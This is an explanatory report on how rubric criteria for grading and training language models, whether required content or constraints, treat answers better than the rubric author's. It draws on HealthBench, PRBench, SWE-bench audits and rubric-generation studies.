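# Inclusion checklists and constraint criteria in rubrics: which leaves room for answers better than the author's?

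## What are inclusion criteria and constraint criteria?

A rubric is a list of written criteria, usually weighted, for grading answers to a particular question. Examiners have long used rubrics to mark essays. AI developers use them to grade language models on open-ended tasks, such as medical advice or legal analysis, where no answer key can determine whether an answer is right. HealthBench, for example, contains 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. More recently, developers have also used rubrics to train models, turning the grade into a reward so that the model learns to write answers that score higher.

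An inclusion criterion names specific content that an answer must contain, such as "recommends a CT scan". A constraint criterion forbids something or requires a general property, such as brevity, without naming content that must appear. The difference becomes important once a model can write better answers than the rubric's author, because the author can only name content they have thought of.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

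A second language model, the judge, usually does the grading. It receives the question, the answer and the criteria, and returns a yes or a no for each criterion. The judge instructions printed in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) require an answer to satisfy every part of a criterion that has several parts, but not to give every example listed after "such as". Exact wording rarely matters. *ARES* (2026) instructs its rubric generator to describe a concept or fact and to avoid string matching, so a paraphrase counts.

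Model judges make mistakes, though perhaps no more than people do. For *PRBench*, a benchmark of legal and financial questions, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had experts and several models grade the same answers. The model they chose as judge agreed with the experts about as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

A rule called the aggregation then combines the verdicts into one number, usually a weighted sum. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) also tried giving the judge the whole list and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10.

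Reinforcement learning uses that number as its reward. The model being trained is called the policy, and is best thought of as a probability distribution over possible answers. The policy writes answers, the judge scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The base model is the policy before training on the rubric.

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the policy writes a group of answers (16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues), and each answer's reward matters only relative to the rest of its group. *Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) defines an answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4, so training pushes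 the policy towards the last answer and away from the first. An additional term, the KL penalty, can keep the policy close to a reference model. If all the answers score the same, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, the policy learns nothing from that group, although the KL penalty can still change it. Similarly, when the reward is a weighted sum of criteria, a criterion that every answer meets adds the same amount to every score and has no effect on the advantages. Such a criterion is saturated, and a whole rubric can saturate in the same way.

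### Four kinds of criterion

One rubric from Gunjal and colleagues is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient in the first four hours. The patient has severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The researchers started from a reference answer, meaning a model answer by an expert or a stronger AI. In it, the full correction is 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit for amounts of dissolved salts), but the recommended initial dose is only about 150 mEq. A language model turned this answer into seven criteria. One, with the top weight of 5, requires a clear recommendation of about 150 mEq. This criterion is **required content**, the only one of the four kinds that is an inclusion criterion.

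A **required property** is a quality that answers with quite different content could share. Gunjal and colleagues also tested a short generic list that they applied to every question, and one item requires the response to be "concise and to the point". Other properties are much more demanding. The instructions for rubric writing in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) say to avoid rubrics that merely check "whether A is mentioned" and to use criteria such as whether a section of the answer truly advances the task.

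A **prohibition of named content** rules out one particular thing. *PRBench* gives the example "The response discusses IRC Section 355", which carries negative points for a question where that section of the US tax code is irrelevant.

A **prohibition of a kind of error** rules out a whole class of faults and leaves the judge to recognise them. One example, also from Gunjal and colleagues' generic list, is that the answer should contain no factual errors or hallucinations.

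The last three kinds are all constraints, but some can still penalise an answer for going beyond the author's knowledge. To penalise a discussion of Section 355, the author must know that it has no bearing on the case. If a sharper lawyer sees that it does, the better answer discusses it and loses points, just as a better answer would lose points for omitting something the author wrongly thought essential. Both "mentions X" and "does not mention X" depend on the author being right about whether good answers need X. Experts sometimes get this wrong, or at least disagree about it. When Akyürek and colleagues had independent specialists review the criteria in their benchmark, the specialists endorsed 93.9% of them. A ban on factual errors doesn't require the author to be right about a particular fact, but the judge must know enough to spot the error.

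Some criteria don't fit neatly into one kind. For example, "Suggests practical ways to save electricity" requires a type of content but no particular suggestion, so it falls between required content and a required property. The more specific a criterion is, the closer it is to an inclusion criterion.

Other researchers divide criteria slightly differently. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, from absence-based criteria, which cover errors and forbidden content. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same terms. Presence-based criteria are mostly inclusion criteria, but Ryu and colleagues also count a required tone as presence-based, whereas this report treats it as a constraint because tone is a property of the answer. Figures on presence-based criteria therefore apply closely but not exactly to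 inclusion criteria.

### Form and sign

An author can write any of the four kinds of criteria with positive or negative points, so a criterion with negative points isn't necessarily a constraint.

| Kind | Worded to earn points | Worded to lose points |
|---|---|---|
| Required content (inclusion) | Mentions the risk of overcorrection | Fails to mention the risk of overcorrection |
| Required property (constraint) | Is concise | Is overly verbose |
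| Prohibition of named content (constraint) | Does not discuss Section 355 | Discusses Section 355 |
| Prohibition of a kind of error (constraint) | Contains no factual errors | Contains a factual error |

A criterion that deducts one point if an answer "fails to mention X" is an inclusion criterion, because the only way to avoid the penalty is to mention X. One way to test a criterion is to apply it to a blank page. A blank page passes every prohibition, since it contains no errors and discusses no forbidden topic, but it fails every inclusion criterion, whether the criterion adds points or deducts them. Ryu and colleagues include a similar rule in one of their grading prompts. The judge must classify an item by its wording before looking at the answer, and content missing from the answer never makes the item absence-based.

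The rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues show how easily form and sign come apart. Their generation prompt gives a language model the question and the reference answer and asks for 7 to 20 items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a weight. There are four categories:

- Essential: critical facts or safety checks, weight 5.
- Important: key reasoning or completeness, weight 3 or 4.
- Optional: helpful style or extra depth, weight 1 or 2.
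- Pitfall: common mistakes or omissions, weight −1 or −2.

Counting every pitfall as a constraint overstates how much these rubrics constrain answers. In the medical version of the prompt, every pitfall has to open with "Does not mention …" or "Recommends …". The first opening always turns the pitfall into a requirement to include something, worded negatively, and the second prohibits specific content. Neither can prohibit a general kind of error. The sample pitfalls in both the medical and the science prompt use "Does not mention".

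The bicarbonate rubric has only one pitfall, which deducts a point if the answer "does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". A positive item already gives 4 points for explaining partial correction as a way to avoid complications from overcorrection, so the rubric scores nearly the same content twice, once by adding points and once by deducting one.

The signs of the weights are also inconsistent. For training with a weighted sum, Gunjal and colleagues gave pitfalls a weight of +0.9. They explain in a footnote that pitfalls are worded positively, such as "The response avoids misinformation", so an answer gains by satisfying them. Their printed examples don't fit that description. A weight of +0.9 on "Does not mention the risks …" would reward an answer for leaving out the risks. One of their chemistry rubrics gives −1 to a pitfall that reads "must not incorrectly assume"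 something, which, taken literally, would penalize an answer that complied.

The same negative item can work as a prohibition or as an inclusion criterion, depending on how the judge reads it. Mahmoud and colleagues tell their judges to decide only whether the description is true of the answer, and to ignore whether that is good or bad. *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, adds that when a negative criterion also describes what a good answer would do, the judge must disregard that description and look only for the fault. The judge in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) does nearly the opposite. It counts a pitfall as committed if the bad thing is there, or if the answer "fails to include what the pitfall requires". Suppose the item is "Recommends the full dose instead of explaining partial correction", and an answer recommends no dose and explains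 nothing. That answer would not be penalized under the *LexRubric* rule, but it could well lose the points under the other.

### Two ways to add up the points

Two formulas are used most often. Let $P$ be the total of the positive weights in a rubric and $N$ the total size of the negative weights. For each answer, let $G$ be the positive points it gains and $F$ the total size of the penalties for its faults.

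The credit formula, which Mahmoud and colleagues use, divides by all the weights and pays an answer for each fault it avoids:

$$\text{score} = \frac{G + (N - F)}{P + N}$$

The deduction formula divides by the positive weights only:

$$\text{score} = \frac{G - F}{P}$$

Akyürek and colleagues score *PRBench* this way, following HealthBench. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) presents it as the standard choice for training, with each score clipped between 0 and 1. A criterion with negative points can only lower the score, so an answer gains no points for avoiding faults.

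If an answer to the bicarbonate question gets everything right but never mentions overcorrection, it misses the 4-point item and triggers the 1-point pitfall. With $P = 22$, $N = 1$, $G = 18$ and $F = 1$, the credit formula gives 18/23, or 0.78, and the deduction formula gives 17/22, or 0.77.

When a rubric consists only of prohibitions with negative points, the credit formula still works, but the deduction formula is undefined because it divides by $P$, which is zero. The credit formula reduces to $1 - F/N$, so a faultless answer scores 1, as does a blank page. Akyürek and colleagues avoid the division by zero by making sure that every question has at least one positive criterion. A rubric's author could add a token criterion, worth $p$ points, that every answer meets. The score would then be $1 - F/p$, and with clipping, all answers whose penalties reach $p$ would score zero, even if some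 were much worse than others.

When Akyürek and colleagues break their results down by category, some sets of criteria are all negative, so they switch to min-normalized scoring there. This method measures each score from the lowest value the rubric allows, which is equivalent to the credit formula. They recommend it partly because it is less sensitive to whether an author words an item as the presence of a problem or as its absence.

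In GRPO training, both formulas give every answer the same advantage unless clipping sets some scores to zero. $P$ and $N$ are fixed for any one question, so both scores rise linearly with $G - F$. They can differ only in offset and scale, which GRPO removes by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. "Can only deduct" therefore describes the reported score. Training depends on the gap between an answer that commits a fault and one that doesn't, which both formulas preserve.

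### Permitted and rewarded headroom

Headroom is the room a rubric leaves for answers better than its author's. "Better" has to be judged by something other than the rubric score, such as which answer a competent reader would prefer when comparing the two without the rubric. A rubric permits headroom if the better answer loses no points for what makes it better, and rewards headroom if the answer gains points for it.

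Suppose an answer to the bicarbonate question warns of a danger that the rubric's author overlooked. No criterion mentions the warning, so an answer that meets all the listed criteria gets the same score with or without it. The rubric permits this improvement but does not reward it. If there is good reason to think 150 mEq is the wrong dose and the answer recommends another, it loses 5 of the 22 positive points, so the rubric does not permit that improvement.

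Some rubric generators now screen for this. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) gives its generator only the task, without a reference answer, and instructs it to keep a criterion only if high-quality answers that differ in substance can all meet it. The 150 mEq item would fail that test if a second dose were defensible. The test protects permitted headroom but does not by itself create rewarded headroom. The same generator also separates hard rules, whose violation makes an answer unacceptable, from principles, which an answer satisfies to a degree. Scoring a property by degree can give the better of two good answers a higher score, whereas a yes-or-no criterion gives both the same score once they pass.

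## How does each kind of criterion score an answer better than its author's?

Suppose a firm asks how to cut its late deliveries, and supplies a budget and a year of delivery records. The rubric's author works out a plan before writing any criteria. The records show long drives to outlying customers and too few drivers in the evenings, so the author would open a second warehouse, change the driver shifts, buy tracking software and notify customers of delays. The plan is sound and would improve deliveries.

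An inclusion rubric turns that plan into a list worth 8 points: 3 for a second warehouse, 2 for new driver shifts, 2 for tracking software and 1 for customer notices. A constraint rubric, also worth 8 points, names none of these measures. It gives 3 points if the plan follows from the data supplied, 2 if there are no arithmetic errors, 2 if nothing goes over budget, and 1 if the answer includes what would show that the plan is failing. That last item requires a type of content but doesn't specify which warning sign to give.

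Suppose one answer checks which goods were in the late orders and finds that most of those orders were waiting for parts from a single supplier. It recommends replacing that supplier and keeps only the customer notices. This plan costs less than the author's and reduces lateness more, so the firm's managers would choose it. A judge that makes no mistakes would score this answer and four others as follows.

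| Answer | Inclusion rubric | Constraint rubric |
|---|---|---|
| The author's plan, with reasons | 8/8 | 8/8 |
| The supplier plan, with reasons | 1/8 | 8/8 |
| The author's plan plus the finding about the supplier | 8/8 | 8/8 |
| A bare list of the author's four measures | 8/8 | 4/8 |
| A blank page | 0/8 | 4/8 |

The inclusion rubric scores the best plan one point higher than a blank page and seven points lower than a list with no reasoning. It gives no points for the finding about the supplier, even when the answer also contains the author's whole plan. An answer can therefore go beyond the author's plan without losing points only if it also recommends everything the author wanted, including a warehouse that the firm may no longer need.

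The constraint rubric permits both but doesn't reward them, because the author's plan already has full marks. A firm that chose by score alone would have to pick at random among three answers of different quality. The rubric also gives the bare list the same score as the blank page, because the list breaks no prohibition and has neither of the required properties.

The two rubrics would push training in opposite directions on the supplier plan and the bare list. Suppose the policy writes the four answers other than the blank page as one GRPO group. Under the inclusion rubric, the supplier plan has an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others, including the bare list, has +0.58. Under the constraint rubric, the bare list has −1.73 and each of the others has +0.58, so the supplier plan becomes more probable. The policy doesn't learn to prefer the supplier plan to the author's answer under either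 rubric, and it would learn nothing from a saturated rubric.

Ties among good answers are a common problem with rubrics of both forms. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubric research, concludes that yes-or-no criteria separate poor answers from acceptable ones but are worse at separating good answers from excellent ones. It cites JudgmentBench, a benchmark of legal tasks, where rubric scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.150 with the quality ranking of the answers, while comparing the answers in pairs gave 0.908. A value of 1 means two orderings match exactly, and 0 means they have no relation.

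How far the example generalises depends on the wording of the criteria. If the inclusion criterion had been "identifies the main cause of the delays" instead of naming a warehouse, the supplier plan would have earned those points, but the criterion would then be close to a required property. Scores under the constraint rubric depend heavily on how the judge reads "follows from the data". A strict judge who checked the records might decide that they point to the supplier and deny the author's plan those 3 points. The supplier plan would then win by 8 to 5. So an answer the rubric's author did not foresee can score higher under a demanding property, if the judge can see why the answer is better.

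A checklist written from one answer tends to name only that answer's route. *When Rubrics Fail* (Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues, 2026) argues that when many outputs are equally valid, a reference answer contains only one of them, and criteria drawn from it penalise the rest. *Rubricon* (2026), which describes a system for generating rubrics, reports this problem in practice. When its developers added criteria wherever an answer fell short of an expert's, the new criteria tended to turn the expert's particular choices into requirements.

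### When the author is wrong

In the example so far, the author's plan was sound but not the best. Suppose instead that a second warehouse would delay deliveries, because splitting the stock would leave both sites short of parts. An answer that explains this and recommends the other three measures scores 5/8 on the inclusion rubric, while a plan that includes the warehouse still scores 8/8. The constraint rubric can reverse that ranking, but only if the judge notices that the warehouse recommendation doesn't follow from the data.

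*RubricBench* (2026), which compares model-written rubrics with human ones, includes a real case of this kind. The question lacked information needed for a calculation, but the model-written rubric required a number. Under that rubric, an answer that pointed out the gap was rejected, while one that assumed a figure (such as 3%) and calculated correctly from it was accepted. The human rubric required the answer to ask for clarification, so the results were reversed.

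A required item can also be merely useless. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) gives the example of a proposed criterion that the answer to a multiple-choice question about prime numbers must check the options in at least two separate steps. The paper's method takes an answer that fails the criterion, has a model edit it to pass, and uses another comparison to decide whether the edit improved it. Here the answer had already justified its choice in one step, and splitting that step in two did not improve the answer, so the method rejected the criterion. The warehouse criterion would fail the same test on the supplier plan, since adding a warehouse would only add cost. But running that test requires having the supplier plan or something like it.

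Prohibitions can be wrong too. Suppose the author adds a 3-point penalty to the constraint rubric for any answer that recommends changing suppliers, because they believe a contract binds the firm for two more years. In fact, the contract allows the firm to leave after repeated late shipments, and the supplier plan quotes the clause. The supplier plan now scores 5/8 under the deduction formula, while the author's own plan, which keeps the current supplier, still scores 8/8.

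A wrong prohibition seems to do much the same damage as a wrong requirement, but it is harder to make by mistake. A prohibition of named content can only penalise what its author had in mind, so an author who bans a change of supplier must have thought of that option and rejected it. The warehouse requirement takes points from every plan without a warehouse, including plans its author never imagined.

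If a criterion bans factual errors in general, the risk is instead that the judge is wrong. A judge that also treats the contract as binding may count a true statement about the exit clause as an error.

### Pooling and recognising good points

An inclusion rubric could be better than any answer its authors would write. Several experts can contribute criteria, so the list can cover more than one person knows. An expert may also recognise a good point that they would never have produced.

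Developers of medical benchmarks already work this way. Of the fourteen clinicians from seven Chinese hospitals who worked on *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), seven wrote criteria, three checked the evidence, two settled disputes and two set the scope. Every criterion that made a medical claim needed a traceable source. This partly answers the complaint in *GAPS* (2025) that people wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria without a stated basis in evidence, so it is unclear whether "correct" answers match the guidelines. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), a second clinician reviews each rubric and looks specifically for missing criteria. That goes further than the review for *PRBench* by Akyürek and colleagues, in which specialists only agreed or disagreed with existing criteria and so could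 identify bad criteria but not add missing ones.

Pooling authors' criteria helps some better answers but not others. Suppose a second author joins the delivery rubric, spots the supplier problem and adds a criterion worth 3 points for finding it, which brings the total to 11. The first author's plan plus the finding scores 11/11, while that plan alone scores 8/11, so the rubric rewards an improvement the first author had missed. But the supplier plan scores only 4/11, half as much as the first author's plan alone. Each route added to the list becomes something else a complete answer must contain, even if a sensible reader would choose between the routes.

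The experts could instead keep only the criteria that all of them endorse. In the delivery example, perhaps only the criterion about customer notices would remain. The supplier plan would pass, but so would almost any other answer.

*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading open-text legal answers, proposes a way around this. Each alternative solution gets its own scoring path, and the grader judges any follow-on error against the candidate's earlier decision. If the delivery rubric gave 7 points either for the warehouse, shifts and software or for tracing and fixing the supplier problem, the supplier plan would score 8/8. This works for every route that at least one rubric author foresaw.

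It is harder to dismiss the argument that people can recognize a good criterion they would not have thought of themselves. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, a language model drafts each rubric, starting from a physician's original reply. Physicians then flag missing criteria, wrong weights and overlooked considerations in repeated rounds until they have nothing more to change. The model may well propose a good criterion that none of the physicians would have thought of, and they only have to see that it is good.

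However, all of this recognition happens before the answer being graded exists. A logistics expert who read the supplier plan would probably see its merit at once, but an expert who approved the list last month could not have taken the plan into account. A criterion such as "the plan follows from the data supplied" leaves the judge to recognise the plan's merit when grading it. If recognising is easier than producing, that supports constraint criteria at least as much as lists. The choice then depends on whether experts who have not seen the answer recognise merit better than a model judge that has. With a weak judge, the experts' list may still be the safer option.

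### How physicians scored on HealthBench

HealthBench offers a rough test of whether a checklist can score an answer higher than its authors' own, because physicians wrote the rubrics and physicians also answered the questions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries, and the conversations cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. National Law Review's *HealthBench* reports 48,562 criteria.

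Each HealthBench criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes one worth +7, "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections", and one worth −8, "Recommends a double-dose of warfarin after missing a dose". The study used 3,611 HealthBench questions to audit the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results. About 70% of the criteria it applied describe what a good response should include, and about 30% describe content to avoid. Some of the 70% are not strictly inclusion criteria, because HealthBench also grades qualities such as communication.

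The judge is GPT-4.1. On a random sample of 3,000 graded examples, Agnoli and colleagues found that it agreed with physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with one another (macro-F1 agreement scores of 0.707 and 0.681, out of 1).

HealthBench uses the deduction formula but clips only the average over all conversations, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). A single conversation can therefore score below zero, so a harmful answer can score lower than a blank page, which would score zero.

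In practice, answers lose most of their points by leaving things out. *Cura 1T* (2026), a paper on a medical model, reports that most of the base model's failures on HealthBench Hard and HealthBench Professional were omissions of required points, not penalties. HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 especially difficult cases from HealthBench, and HealthBench Professional is a later benchmark that builds on the original. Agnoli and colleagues found a similar pattern in Google's summaries, which earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy but only 21.6% of those for completeness.

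The Decoder reports that doctors who wrote their answers without help scored lowest on this test. When OpenAI gave doctors its September 2024 models' answers to edit, the doctors improved them. That is some evidence for the argument from recognition, because the same profession that wrote the weakest answers could still tell what was missing from better ones. By April 2025, o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored the doctors, who could no longer improve the models' answers.

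By the rubric's standard, o3 scored 0.60, so about 40% of the net points were still available. The physicians who wrote the criteria had thought of things that the physicians who edited the answers didn't add. The pooled list may contain more than a single doctor would supply, or many criteria may reflect what one particular doctor would have said and a second doctor saw no need for.

Scores on HealthBench Consensus, a subset of criteria that at least two physicians validated, give some support to the second explanation. In a chart published by OpenAI, GPT-5-thinking scores 95.7% on the consensus criteria and 67.2% on the full benchmark, while the much weaker GPT-4o scores 88.7% and 32.0%. Even the older model does well on the criteria physicians agreed on, and most of the difference between the models comes from the rest. The other criteria aren't necessarily idiosyncratic, because physicians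 may find it easier to agree on basic points, which are also the easiest to satisfy.

The doctors' low scores may also reflect how short their answers are, since a short answer has less room for the items on a list. For *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, the experts' answers averaged 94 words, against 200 to 500 for typical model outputs. OpenAI cautions that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies to medical questions, so the format may favour the models.

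Still, the checklist can't be the whole explanation, because models also do well when people rate answers without one. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), a study of diabetes counselling, raters who didn't know the source of each answer scored it from 1 to 5 on six general qualities. The model's answers averaged 4.37 and the clinicians' 3.58. But the answers differed markedly in length there too, and the raters may have mistaken length for quality.

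### A second comparison, with more time

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, gave the doctors better conditions. It contains 525 cases in which clinicians ask for help with consultations, documentation or research. The doctors who wrote answers had unlimited time and access to the web. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports these scores:

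| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

The physicians no longer come last. They are level with one leading model of the time and less than five points behind the plain version of GPT-5.4. More time and better access to sources probably helped them. The choice of cases may also have helped, because about a third came from doctors looking for the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. Both would tend to lower the models' scores. However, OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own product on it, which could have worked against the physicians.

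The scoring procedure also adjusts for answer length, which should reduce the advantage of writing more to cover a list. Some published results leave out this adjustment. For example, the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives an unadjusted score of 59.18 for a fairly small medical model, so the score doesn't show that the model matches ChatGPT for Clinicians.

Models have improved since April. *InclusionMed* (2026) ran 22 recent models on HealthBench Professional with the length adjustment and reported results by category for ten of the strongest. Their median score was 69.1 for patient communication, 48.8 for safety and ethics, and 47.0 for medical calculation. All three are higher than the physicians' overall score of 43.7, though the physicians may have scored differently on those particular cases. *InclusionMed* dropped the original HealthBench from its index because the scores no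 longer separated current models well enough.

These results are strong evidence that an inclusion rubric doesn't limit models to the level of the people who wrote it. Models can score well above a typical physician by covering more of what physicians collectively ask for, as the third answer in the delivery example did. Neither comparison shows how the rubrics would treat an answer, from a physician or a model, that left out listed items for a good reason, as the supplier plan did. Such an answer would lose points just as if the items had been left out through ignorance.

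## Do inclusion criteria mark down good AI answers in practice?

Sound answers do lose points for leaving out content the rubric's author wanted. It is hard to say how often, because someone first has to establish, without the rubric, that an answer is sound. The clearest cases come from programming, where engineers can check whether a program works.

### Coding tests that reject working programs

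SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a model receives a description of a problem and the unfixed code, then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code) that has to pass hidden tests. The tests come from the original fix, so some work like inclusion criteria, checking for details of that fix as well as for the behaviour the description asks for.

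OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced implementation details that the description did not require, which caused many working patches to fail. For example, one task asks for Python type hints to appear in diagrams, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A patch that draws the right diagrams fails if it has no function of that name. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for functionality that the description left out.

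The auditors chose tasks that o3 found hard, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower than 35.5%. Still, 35.5% of the 138 audited tasks is 49, almost 10% of the full 500, and the unaudited tasks may include more.

Strict tests also favour models trained on information about the author's solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly specify. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later release of the software.

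OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Two of the four main faults are overly strict tests and tests that check too little, which let incomplete fixes pass. OpenAI attributes the strictness to developers writing the tests to validate one specific change, rather than to set a standard that any implementation could meet. Criteria drawn from a reference answer are similarly based on one specific solution.

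### Code rubrics that try to allow other solutions

Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, tried to grade patches without this fault. For each SWE-bench Verified task, an AI agent explored the original code and wrote a rubric, typically of about ten weighted yes-or-no criteria. The agent was given the length of the developers' patch but not its content, and was told to write only criteria that any correct implementation could meet. A judge then graded 7,291 patches from 15 AI systems without running any code. Patches that passed the benchmark's tests scored 0.836 on average, and those that failed scored 0.513.

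In one task, the rubric accepted a solution that the tests rejected. The task description is of a crash that happens when someone enters an extremely large number in a date. Thirteen of the 15 systems extended the existing error handler to cover this case, so that the software returns the date as entered. The tests require the text "0-0-0", which isn't in the description, and all 15 patches failed. The rubric gave nine of those 13 patches full marks and the developers' patch only 0.773.

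Patches that resembled the developers' solution still scored higher overall. Gerek and colleagues compared each patch that passed the tests with the developers' patch, ignoring differences in variable names. The 38% that shared less than half of its code patterns averaged 0.777, against 0.872 for the rest. The gap was widest on criteria about which files and functions to change (0.680 against 0.793), even though the agent was told to avoid naming a location unless the task required it.

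Some of the gap may be deserved, since patches that resemble the original could be better in ways the tests don't check. Judge errors also make individual scores unreliable. For one task, four patches made exactly the same change, but three scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24. Of the 3,685 patches that passed, 289 (7.8%) scored no higher than the average failing patch. Overly specific criteria, judge errors and real shortcomings could all have contributed to those low scores.

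The rubrics had four groups of criteria. The group on files and functions came closest to requiring specific content, while the "integrity" group mostly prohibited side effects, such as weakened tests or unnecessary dependencies. The table shows how the developers' own patches scored on each group, and how often the score from that group alone ranked a passing patch above a failing one for the same task (chance is 50%).

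| What the criteria check | Developers' own patches | Passing patch ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| Files and functions changed | 0.750 | 77% |
| Match with the description | 0.819 | 77% |
| Behaviour when run | 0.834 | 76% |
| Integrity | 0.883 | 58% |

Patches that the projects had accepted lost the fewest points on the integrity criteria, but those criteria were the worst at identifying patches that work, because a patch can avoid every side effect without fixing the bug. Accepted patches lost the most points on the criteria about files and functions, which were among the best at telling passing patches from failing ones. Replacing specific criteria with prohibitions would therefore protect unusual solutions but make it harder to tell which patches work.

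### How common are rigid criteria in expert rubrics?

In *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), three experts examined 85 rubrics from five collections, two of them written by people and three by models, and listed eight common faults. One fault, "misaligned or rigid", covers rubrics that grade the wrong thing or impose needlessly strict requirements that would predictably penalise good answers. For example, a rubric would be rigid if it required one programming library for a task that several libraries could handle.

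The experts found this fault in 63.2% of the human-written rubrics and 20.0% of the machine-written ones. Those percentages fit 12 of 19 rubrics and 6 of 30, so the true rate for human authors could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. Rigidity alone must be somewhat less common, because the category also includes rubrics that grade the wrong thing. Pairs of experts agreed about this fault 80% of the time, the lowest rate among the eight faults. The experts judged only the wording of the rubrics and didn't measure how many good answers lost points.

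Machine-written rubrics had other problems. They more often relied on subjective terms such as "clear" or "appropriate" (86.7% against 52.6%), and more often gave similar scores to answers of different quality (40.0% against 21.1%). Qi and colleagues accept listing specific things to include as one way to make a subjective term precise. Rubric writers who do this may make their rubrics less vague but more rigid.

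In the *PRBench* review by Akyürek and colleagues, specialists endorsed 93.9% of the criteria. That result and the 63.2% could both be true if many expert rubrics contain a questionable criterion but most of their criteria are sound. The 63.2% is a share of whole rubrics, and one bad criterion is enough to put a rubric in that group. The expert rubrics for the *PRBench* tasks used in *Rubricon* average 16.6 criteria. If 6.1% of criteria are disputed and the disputes fall at random, about 65% of rubrics that long would contain at least one disputed criterion. Disputes probably cluster, which would lower the figure, and the two studies cover different rubrics, so the close match may be a coincidence.

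Reviewers may also endorse a criterion without noticing that it is too strict. In a later version of their paper, Qi and colleagues had a model rewrite half the criteria in a set of good rubrics to make them needlessly strict. Another model's ratings of how relevant the criteria were fell only a little (an effect size of 0.38), but its ratings of how essential they were fell sharply (2.04). A panel of three other models confirmed the second result. If human reviewers behave similarly, asking them whether a criterion is relevant will miss many rigid ones.

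*Rubrics on Trial* provides more evidence that faults in a rubric are hard to spot by reading it. In the study, a model added a plausible but harmful criterion to existing rubrics. Two other models then chose between the original and altered rubrics, either by reading both or by comparing answers written to satisfy each. On HealthBench rubrics, one model chose correctly 40% of the time when reading the rubrics and 91% when comparing answers. The other chose correctly 15% and 76% of the time. Human specialists may be better at noticing a harmful criterion, but comparing answers would probably help them too.

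### Testing a criterion against another good answer

*Rubricon* dropped the step that drew new criteria from an expert's answer because it tended to turn the expert's choices into requirements. The paper gives no figures for how often this happened, so it is evidence that the problem occurs, but not of how common it is.

In the version they kept, a model writes an answer that meets every current criterion, and a reviewer who sees only the question and that answer says what is missing. Adding criteria this way slightly raised the average correlation with the rankings from expert rubrics, from 0.388 to 0.395. This approach can still miss a different solution, but it doesn't treat one expert's answer as the standard.

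*Rubrics on Trial* tests each proposed criterion in two ways. The first test takes an answer that meets the criterion, edits it so that it no longer does, and checks whether it gets worse. The second starts with a strong answer that fails the criterion, edits it to pass, and checks whether it gets better. The second test is needed because the first is biased towards keeping the criterion. For example, removing the warehouse from a plan built around one would leave a gap, even if a plan with no warehouse could have been better. The criterion is kept only if the answer that meets it is judged better in both tests, and a tie counts against it.

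The researchers used the finished rubrics to choose between pairs of answers with known preferences, taken from nine test sets. Average accuracy was 79.24% with both tests, 77.25% with only the second, 76.11% with only the first, and 71.07% for rubrics that a model wrote in a single step. The second test was therefore more useful than the more obvious first one. Adding it to the first improved results on every set except a coding set.

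A gain of about three percentage points suggests that unnecessary criteria harm rankings modestly. However, models wrote the criteria and the alternative answers, and also compared the answers, so the gain might differ for criteria written by experts. Accuracy on pairs also doesn't measure how many good answers the discarded criteria would have marked down.

### How much of the JudgmentBench gap is due to the criteria?

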